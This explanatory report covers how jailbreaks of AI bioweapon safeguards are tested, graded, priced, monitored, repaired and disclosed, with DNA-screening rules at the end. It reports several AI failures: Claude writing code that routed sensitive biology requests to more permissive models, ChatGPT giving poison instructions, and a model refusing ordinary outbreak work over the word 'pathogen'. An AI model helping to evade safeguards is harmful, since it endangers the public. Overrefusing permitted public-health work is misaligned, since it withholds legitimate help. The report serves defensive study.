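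A language model drafted the requests. Two experts then rated whether each one made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use research, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. For each domain, this produced 36 technical requests, and the researchers added 36 simpler ones that were plainly harmful.

Testers keep questions like these secret because a list of the most useful things to ask could help an attacker. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to refuse them without making it any safer in general. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge whether the questions were realistic. FAR.AI published its method but sent the unredacted transcripts only to the companies whose models had failed.

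A test also needs harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Scale AI notes that many benchmarks measure jailbreaks and excessive refusals separately, and it designed its FORTRESS benchmark to cover both.

Finally, testers should report what they did not try. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 combinations of known attack techniques they tested, but more than 100 million combinations were possible. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

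### Grading the answers

Anthropic grades a jailbroken answer by comparing it with answers from a helpful-only model. It identifies details that recur across the helpful-only answers and counts how many of them the jailbroken answer contains. This shows how much of the available help the attacker got, although a mistake that both models make would still earn credit.

In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in 2025, the answers that passed contained about 69% as many of these details as the helpful-only answers across all eight questions combined. On one question they contained slightly more. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The pass marks added up to about 63% of the helpful-only score, so the 69% reflects where Anthropic set the pass marks more than how much a jailbreak could extract.

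FAR.AI's grader, a language model, counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the expected harmful details. To check the grader, team members labelled 600 replies by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology.

An error rate that high could hide a universal jailbreak. If the grader missed a third of every biology attack's successes, an attack that worked on all the requests would appear to work on only 67% of them, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the researchers counted ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, but their biology counts are probably too low.

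The people who labelled the replies were experts in red-teaming, not in biology or weapons, so they could judge whether a reply was specific and consistent but not whether its instructions would work.

A model used as a grader may also refuse to grade some submissions. Anthropic used Claude to grade its public challenge, and Claude declined to grade about 1% of the submissions, including 10% of those for one question. According to Sharma and colleagues, regrading would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

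### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose an attacker needs answers to eight questions and has a 50% chance of getting each one. If the attempts are independent and the attacker gets only one try per question, the chance of getting all eight is

0.5⁸ = 0.0039, or about 0.4%.

If the chance is p for each question, the chance for all n questions is pⁿ. The table shows how quickly this falls as a project gets longer.

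| Chance per question | All 8 questions | All 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | practically zero |
| 75% | 10% | less than one in a million |
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 92% | about 60% |

An attacker with a long project therefore needs a jailbreak that works almost every time.

Real attackers can do better than the table suggests because they can try again. With r independent tries, the chance of getting an answer to one question rises to

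1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

If each try has a 50% chance of success and the attacker gets five tries per question, the chance of answering any one question is about 97%. The chance of answering all eight rises from 0.4% with one try per question to 78% with five. Limiting the number of tries, for example by closing suspicious accounts, can therefore be as useful as blocking a larger share of them.

Retrying helps an attacker only if they can tell correct instructions from plausible mistakes, because otherwise they will not know when to stop.

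An attacker's attempts are not independent, because someone who has worked out why one request succeeded can use the same approach on the next. A strategy might take days to find and then work on most of the remaining questions with small changes. But every version of it may fail on some questions, and repeating the same attempt on those achieves little.

### What a week of public attacks found

The public challenge gives some idea of how much attackers gain from retrying and learning from feedback. In February 2025, after the study with 405 invited testers, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told them whether each answer passed.

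Of the 339 people who passed the first question, only four answered all eight, and none of them finished in the first five days. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Four out of 339 is 1.2%, and the true share of successful participants was lower if other people tried the first question and failed. The number of participants would fall from 339 to four over seven more questions if about 53% of those who passed each question also passed the next. This is close to the 50% in the example above, but these participants could try as often as they liked, and some may have dropped out because they lost interest.

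Sharma and colleagues judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. They called a second jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer and substantially rework the approach for some of the other questions. The remaining two participants got the model to answer every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak, which is probably this one. The week of testing can therefore count as four failures of the safeguards, or as one if only universal jailbreaks count.

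Reusing a strategy also took work. After answering seven questions, participants still needed at least three hours of active effort to answer the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

A real attacker would have no such grader and might have to carry out the instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally repair them during an attack. Both made the challenge easier than a real attack. But a real attacker could spend months instead of a week, and people have since had much more practice attacking classifiers. The questions were about chemistry, so the hours do not transfer directly to biology.

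### Paying people to keep looking

A challenge tests one version of a system for a limited time, while a bug bounty pays people to keep looking for weaknesses and report them to the developer. In May 2025, Anthropic's programme offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak that earns the top reward, they make $520 an hour.

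A bounty reveals only the jailbreaks people choose to report, and someone could sell one elsewhere for more. Anthropic therefore said it would look for black markets and reconsider its rewards if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid. It also planned to count how many people were actively searching, because a lack of reports is weak evidence that the safeguards hold if few people are looking.

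Researchers outside these programmes may not know where to send a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally, so he has both experience of the problem and a direct interest in it.

### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

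The AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so it compares systems by how long its experts need to break them. In tests of biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The attack on the earlier model used a publicly known weakness and worked on 98% of the requests. For the later model, the experts had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89%.

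The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. It is good evidence that the second model was much harder to break, but the number comes from only two models. The first model took only 10 minutes to break because somebody else had already discovered the weakness, so the ratio partly compares using a known attack with developing a new one. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better metrics.

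Safeguards also vary greatly between developers. The institute's experts tested two recent models from different companies and needed about 30 minutes to get past the biological misuse safeguards on one and five hours on the other. An open-weight model took them about 20 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition on AI agent security, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

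The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the institute's team had broken the safeguards against hacking advice in OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That result doesn't show whether the biology safeguards had become stronger or weaker since 2025.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. Its researchers ran 1,000 random combinations of attack techniques against each model and calculated how much an attacker would spend, on average, before finding a universal jailbreak. In simplified form,

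average cost = cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that work.

Of the 1,000 combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, at an average cost of about $58 per jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 worked, at an average cost of $278. None worked for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A random sample of 1,000 combinations can miss the ones that work. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, the sample would miss them all about 5% of the time. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI therefore gives only a lower limit of $14,000 on the cost of finding a working combination. The true cost could be much higher, or there might be none to find.

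The technical report requires a jailbreak to succeed on more than 75% of requests in only one of the five domains, but FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, described the $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, even when an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, so the $58 is not the price of help with a biological weapon.

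Grok 4.5 may be better protected in biology than its overall result suggests, especially since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But FAR.AI's grader missed many real successes in biology, so finding none is less reassuring than it looks.

Expertise made a large difference in the other domains. Of 500 combinations the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted all of them, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is better evidence of strong safeguards than the random search provided, although one person chose all the combinations and did not adapt them to the models' replies.

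The ranking of the models is more useful than the exact prices, because an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would first have to build something similar. FAR.AI found that calculating the cost in other ways changed the prices but not the ranking.

### Why chatbots can still give way within five turns

Cisco found that chatbots' safeguards failed within five turns, which seems to contradict this picture. Constantin, relaying a Wall Street Journal report about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave success rates of 8% to 88%. Many readers probably thought these rates were for questions about biological weapons.

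The 8% to 88% range comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader Cisco test of 15 closed models that covered many kinds of content, including hate speech and profanity. The 88% was for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and the rate fell to 43% with reasoning on. That model was not one of the three chatbots in the Journal's story.

Conley and Chang compared attacks that use a single message with attacks that continue over a conversation:

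| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low rate for single messages is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand a persistent user. The opposite can also happen, as with the Amazon model, so testers need to measure both.

The study gives much less information about biology. In most categories, each model faced only about five attacks, far too few for a reliable rate. Conley and Chang tested the underlying models and warn that the results do not describe finished products with their own filters. Such filters provide much of the protection against bioweapon requests. The researchers also chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not show how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

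Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it will use them to inform its security product, AI Defense, and its report recommends the kind of protection outside the model that security companies sell. The method therefore deserves a close look, but the central claim is credible because the AI Security Institute, a government body with no such product, has also broken the safeguards of every model it has tested.

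The results are easier to reconcile once we compare what each tester attacked and what counted as a success:

| Test | Target | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge | One model with classifiers, chemical weapons | Detailed answers to all eight questions | Four people, after at least 33 hours each |
| AI Security Institute | Two leading models, biological misuse | One strategy that worked on most requests | 10 minutes for the first, over seven hours for the second |
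| Timm and colleagues | Four models, five domains | One fixed attack that worked on more than 75% of requests in any domain | From $58 to more than $14,000 |
| Conley and Chang | 15 models without product filters, many topics | One attack that achieved its aim | 8% to 88% of attacks |

A model can do badly on the last kind of test and well on the others. Suppose each attack has an 11% chance of success, about the rate Conley and Chang found for Claude Opus 4.5. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has about a 90% chance of at least one success, but the chance that eight in a row all succeed is less than one in 40 million. A headline saying that the model was broken and a developer's statement that eight straight successes are very unlikely could both be accurate.

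This calculation should not reassure defenders too much, because attackers can retry and learn. But it does show that a five-turn jailbreak and a seven-hour jailbreak may be very different achievements. The Wall Street Journal's finding matters most if a single answer could help someone who already has most of the necessary skill.

### Claims that nobody has checked

People often post on social media that they have broken a new model within hours of its release. Davies says such posts make jailbreaking look very easy, while some companies' papers make it look very hard. One reason for the difference is that the posts often concern topics the developer has put much less effort into safeguarding. A model that produces an offensive joke may still have strong safeguards against biological misuse.

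A post claiming a jailbreak on biological weapons is usually weak evidence. A screenshot does not show how many attempts failed, whether the answer was correct or whether the same approach would work on another question. The person may also have used a version of the model without its usual filters. Responsible posters leave out the dangerous details, which also prevents readers from checking the claim. A jailbreak is best treated as unconfirmed until the developer or an independent tester reproduces it. The developer should still look into such claims, because checking them takes little effort and many turn out to be true.

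The same questions apply to more careful reports. A New York Times reporter watched the AI Security Institute's team get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, after sending it thousands of automated messages. Because a reporter was there, the claim that the model answered is much more credible. But the article does not name the model or include an expert's assessment of the instructions, so readers cannot tell how much they would have helped someone make a weapon.

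Testers would benefit from a common scale for describing jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has proposed a 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity, with ratings that depend partly on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how widely it works. A similar scale for biology would make it easier to distinguish an isolated answer from sustained help with a weapon.

### When software does the red-teaming

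Developers often replace their classifiers, so a test result may be out of date within months. Skilled testers are scarce, but software can repeat a test on every new version. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated attack that looks for weaknesses by repeatedly querying a model, without needing access to its parameters.

Anthropic has since compared automated red-teaming with human red-teaming. From April to September 2026, it ran bug bounties on three generations of the classifiers that protect its models against biological weapons questions. It then had an automated system attack the same classifiers with the same eight questions, which allowed 24 comparisons. Anthropic reported in the October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while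 the bounties ran for weeks to months.

This result is striking because the system had to beat the best person on each question, not just an average participant. But the result is relative, and the update does not report how detailed the winning answers were, so the system may have got most of the dangerous information or only a little more than people did. The update also compares entries one question at a time, so it does not show that the system found a single strategy that worked on all eight questions.

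The comparison suggests that people working for rewards had missed better attacks, and that a bounty with few successful entries is weaker evidence of safety than it used to seem. It does not mean that anyone could break the classifiers in two days, because a developer's own system has advantages that an outside attacker would lack. It can send as many requests as it needs without losing its account, and the developer can give it a grader based on a helpful-only model.

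Automation also makes expert hours a less useful measure. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle if each attacker has to do it by hand, but much less of one if software can do it overnight. The number of requests an attack needs will matter more, because every request costs the attacker money and gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

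## Detecting misuse and repairing broken safeguards

Blocking classifiers have to run while the user waits, so they miss some attacks. Developers also check conversations afterwards, a practice engineers call offline monitoring.

### How developers find attacks they failed to block

In offline monitoring, slower classifiers check past conversations. Anthropic noted in its 2025 safeguards report that these can do better than blocking classifiers because they can use more time and computation. They can find jailbreaks already in use and measure how often new ones appear. Anthropic also planned to run them on its bug bounty, where it knows who is attacking. The share of bounty participants they catch gives a rough estimate of the share of real attackers they would catch, although real attackers have more reason to hide.

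Monitoring cannot take back an answer, so its value depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose it flags 5% of an attacker's conversations, each independently of the others. The chance that it has flagged at least one after n conversations is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% after one conversation, 40% after ten and 92% after 50. Monitoring should therefore work much better against a beginner who needs months of help than against a trained biologist with one question. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a disguise that fools the monitoring once will probably fool it again.

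An attacker can spread the work over several accounts. If they split 50 conversations equally among ten accounts, banning one account would stop only a tenth of the project. Investigators therefore look for signs that accounts are connected. Anthropic linked one new account to a network it had already banned because both used the same relay servers.

Some attackers also split a project across sessions so that no single session reveals its purpose. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that did this while using Claude to write software for guided weapons. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

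Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and leaked API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. A key stolen from a customer with looser safeguards could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

### Privacy and data retention

Developers can check a conversation for misuse only if someone has stored it. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. These agreements keep trade secrets and patient records private, but they can also hide an attacker's requests. One platform described in Anthropic's threat report used a zero-data-retention service to hide its users' prompts. After Anthropic banned the accounts involved, the users still reached Claude through partners that had these agreements.

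Stored conversations also let a developer search for people who used a new jailbreak before it was reported. The search can go back only as far as the developer's records. Under the 30-day default that Anthropic applies to its Mythos models, those records would never hold more than about a third of the conversations from a three-month weapons project, unless the developer kept flagged ones for longer.

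Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" to its models, and argues that such secrets can give governments early warning of dangerous work. An honest scientist with unpublished results might reasonably find that alarming, because a company could misunderstand the purpose of their research and pass on its details.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduce this risk by leaving the logs with the customer, but that makes it harder to link related accounts. A customer sees only its own users, so it cannot notice when someone splits a question between accounts at different companies. As a compromise, the customer could send the developer a short alert about each flagged account, without the conversation, and the developer could request the text if several alerts seem related.

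### Repairing a safeguard after an attack

When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months.

The faster repair relies on a technique called jailbreak proliferation:

1. Collect examples of the new attack.
2. Have a language model write many variations of them.
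3. Train a new classifier with the variations included.
4. Test the new classifier on attacks and on harmless questions, then put it into service.

The variations matter because a classifier trained only on the reported examples might learn their exact wording, which an attacker could easily change.

Anthropic tested whether a classifier trained on older attacks could stop newer ones. It divided about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half, then trained the classifier on variations of the older attacks. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but putting it into service could add several days.

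This is good evidence that retraining protects against more than the exact attacks a developer has seen. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks probably used ideas from the earlier ones. The testers had also written those attacks before the new classifier existed, so nobody had tried to adapt to it. Anthropic had thousands of examples to learn from, while the first report of a real jailbreak might contain only one. Anthropic expects some future attacks to defeat this kind of repair entirely.

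The repair also raised the classifier's false positive rate on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every repair added as much, five of them would double the original rate. Anthropic thinks it could probably prevent this by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data.

Overblocking can interfere with public health work too. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

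### How often a strong jailbreak would be public

In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It expected that people would rarely find such jailbreaks, and that it would quickly notice and fix any they did find.

As long as the jailbreaks seldom overlap, a simple calculation shows what the estimate requires:

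share of days with a working jailbreak ≈ new jailbreaks per day × days each one lasts.

The speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. If Anthropic needed ten days to notice and repair each jailbreak, the estimate would hold only if a new one appeared no more than once every 50 to 100 days. If it needed two days, the estimate would hold even with a new one every 10 to 20 days.

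Even if the estimate is right, someone working on a weapon for three months would still have a public jailbreak for 9 to 18 days. They could save up their questions and ask dozens of them then. The answers would help less with experiments that went wrong later, when the jailbreak might no longer work. Anthropic expects beginners to need continuing advice on such problems.

Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the answers worse, but 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest this protection is much weaker for more capable models.

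The estimate covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find a strong private one well before bounty hunters and other researchers did. Its later results cast some doubt on this, because its automated system found better attacks than the bounty hunters had, and an attacker with similar software might do the same.

Safeguards can also be off, as Anthropic's biology classifiers were for its contractors for eleven months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected classifier outages to be rare, and that it would treat one as somewhat like a period with a public jailbreak, but worse.

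Anthropic based the estimate on its judgment and early tests, before it had much experience running these classifiers. Checking the estimate would require a record of when each strong jailbreak appeared and when the developer fixed it.

### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company had published such evidence before. In all five, users got around the rules that bar people in certain countries from using Claude. The biology safeguards had more varied results:

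| The user's work | What the biology safeguards did | Help the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests for help with the application | Later, editing of related research documents |
| Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the work off stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones | Data analysis, study design and editing over several weeks |
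| A grant application about how certain viruses resist the immune system | Did not block it | A complete draft from Opus 5 in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Mostly allowed it, by design | Help with building both |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Mostly allowed it, by design | Research help and progress reports |

Most of the help came from a model that answered without being tricked. The first case may be partly an exception, because the later documents described the research in less alarming terms than the original application. The classifier allowed the fourth and fifth cases because Anthropic had built it to stop beginners from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds that could also become medicines.

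In the first case, the classifier had already stopped the requests, but investigators looked further because the application named a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

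The operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. The platform's developer then changed it to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models made by other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which other model received the requests or whether it answered them.

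Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm. Gounder quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and armies fund medical research to protect their troops. Hiding one's identity might indicate a secret programme, but it might also mean that a scientist wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where it was not offered.

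Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the examples "chilling", according to The New York Times.

Koblentz's caution seems better supported by the published evidence. To judge a project, he would want to know the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and whether the country has a weapons programme. Outsiders cannot check any of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved. Even the scientists might not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive.

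The five cases were also selected from the most concerning ones. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### ChatGPT users who asked about weapons and poisons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Employees said that a high school biology student could follow some of the answers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate".

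Users got around the safeguards in some cases, but ChatGPT seems to have answered without a jailbreak in others, though the coverage does not say how often. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026) adds that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got an equally detailed answer, and that the number of dangerous answers is not public. "Hundreds" therefore refers to the people who asked, and the number who received useful instructions could be much smaller.

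OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger. It has reportedly strengthened its safeguards against such requests since then.

OpenAI's decisions before the report also drew criticism. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had classed as high-risk in biology, but that the company still lowered the model's risk rating in autumn 2025. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. The cruise ship outbreak shows that this concern is legitimate, but it does not justify giving a stranger detailed instructions for making a poison.

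Nobody has established whether these users were planning attacks or testing the chatbot. The experts' review makes it credible that some answers were accurate, but the coverage does not show that anyone tried to follow the instructions or that the instructions were unavailable elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that violent groups want this kind of help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains members to jailbreak chatbots, and that some former members said they would willingly use chemical or biological weapons. Pearl is less impressed by the help such groups have received so far. His example is advice on modifying motorcycles for an attack, which he thinks a good book would also have provided.

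### When to ban a user and when to call the police

A ban is quick and needs no proof of intent, but it only removes someone from one service. A serious attacker can open another account or switch to a competitor's model. The developer may then lose track of them without the authorities ever learning that they exist.

A developer should require stronger evidence to report a user to the police than to ban them. Many users who look suspicious are students, novelists or people testing the safeguards, and a police investigation harms an innocent person far more than a blocked question does. Too many weak reports could also distract the police from the few that matter.

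One user in the Journal's story seems to have supplied such evidence. According to Digi.no, this person got detailed instructions for making a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents. In 이's version, the user mentioned harming family while asking the question, which would be worse for OpenAI because the warning would have come before the model finished helping. The remark may have been a joke or a test, but the police are much better placed than a chatbot company to find out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not report any of the incidents and had no legal duty to do so.

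Banning a user may not be enough to prevent violence, as a case unrelated to biology suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 after its systems detected possible misuse, including to further violence, but did not refer her to the police. In February 2026, Canadian police named her as the suspect in the killing of eight people.

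Even in hindsight, we can't judge whether OpenAI should have called the police without knowing how many other banned users had similar conversations and harmed nobody, and what the police could have done with a report. But the case is a strong argument for having trained people assess violent threats before the company closes its review of a banned account.

Looking for stated intent is also a poor way to find the most capable attackers. Anthropic observes that people who announce a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their work look beneficial. Referrals based on explicit threats may therefore stop a poisoner but miss a weapons programme. If a developer suspects such a programme, it can share a pattern of activity with the authorities, as Anthropic did in the first of its five cases, without accusing any individual of a crime.

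### Whom to tell about a jailbreak

Outsiders find many of the weaknesses in developers' models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack shortly before publishing it. Researchers and developers now disagree about whom to tell about a weakness and how long to keep it private.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one involving biological or chemical weapons, a researcher must apply to a bug bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. A researcher who is not accepted or refuses to sign has nowhere safe to send a finding. Trying to get harmful answers from a model may also break the developer's terms of use, and the legal protections for security researchers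 might not apply.

Other companies generally exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers that people report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that the forms offered no way to describe an attack method and no promise of a response.

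They also reject Google's argument about long-term work, since some repairs need only a few examples. Anthropic's retraining test partly supports them, although some attacks need a new kind of defence. Either way, a slow repair is a reason to learn about the problem sooner.

Developers have reason to keep jailbreaks for biological weapons secret, because a working one could help an attacker as soon as someone posts it and might still work on another company's model after the first company repairs its own. But permanent secrecy also lets a developer hide how often its safeguards fail and how slowly it repairs them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. This seems reasonable, because researchers can tell the public that an attack existed without publishing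 a usable version.

Software security has long had a version of this arrangement. People who find a flaw usually give the company a few months to fix it, and can privately tell other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic already follows similar rules for attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone can report an attack without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for biology. Biology would probably need stricter limits on sharing details, but that does not justify stopping researchers from warning other affected companies.

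Such warnings matter because an attack that works on one model may also work on another. The current bounty agreements do not make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may tell another whose model has the same weakness, so one company might repair it while others remain exposed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may also use different models at different stages of their work. The platform in Anthropic's first case switched models automatically whenever it predicted that Claude would refuse.

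Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already warn one another through an information-sharing agreement the group arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and warn every affected developer at once. It would later publish how often jailbreaks appeared and how long each company took to fix them. Those figures would also let others test estimates like Anthropic's one day in five to ten. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but the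 tool's success depends on whether developers respond.

A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for theft. It would need strong security, and it should delete full prompts once the affected companies no longer need them.

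## Laws and controls outside the model

Someone who gets past every safeguard undetected would still need materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a place to work to make a weapon. Governments can control some of these directly, whichever model the person used. They can also require AI developers to have safeguards, although most AI laws so far require developers to publish plans and report harm, without saying how strong the safeguards must be.

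### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies. Someone who cannot get a sample of a dangerous pathogen might try to order its genetic material instead. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step, where a digital design becomes physical material, as the key point at which suppliers can stop misuse. The worry predates chatbots. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

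Suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, and flags any "sequence of concern". The supplier then has to decide whether this customer should have it. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared American, British, industry and international guidance on that decision and found broad agreement:

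- For every order, the supplier verifies who the customer is and collects a name, contact details and an organisation.
- For a sequence of concern, the supplier also checks that the customer does genuine scientific work and has a legitimate use for that particular sequence.
- If the customer is a reseller, the supplier makes sure that somebody has checked the person who will actually use the DNA.

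Most customers never order a sequence of concern, so they notice little of these checks. Checking the intended use is the difficult part. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers asked to explain an order often write only "research purposes". Even a detailed explanation is hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another.

Approval from the customer's own biosafety officer would help, but some reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, researchers at well-established universities often use personal email addresses, so strictly requiring institutional addresses would exclude many of them. Trusted access programmes for AI models have the same problem with scientists whose institutions are harder to verify.

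### Which screening rules are binding

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, which replaces a 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. To gain approval, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

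The biggest change is that the government will check whether the screening works. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and red-team the screening software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

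The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised.

The requirements take effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027. Britain and the EU are not ahead:

| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
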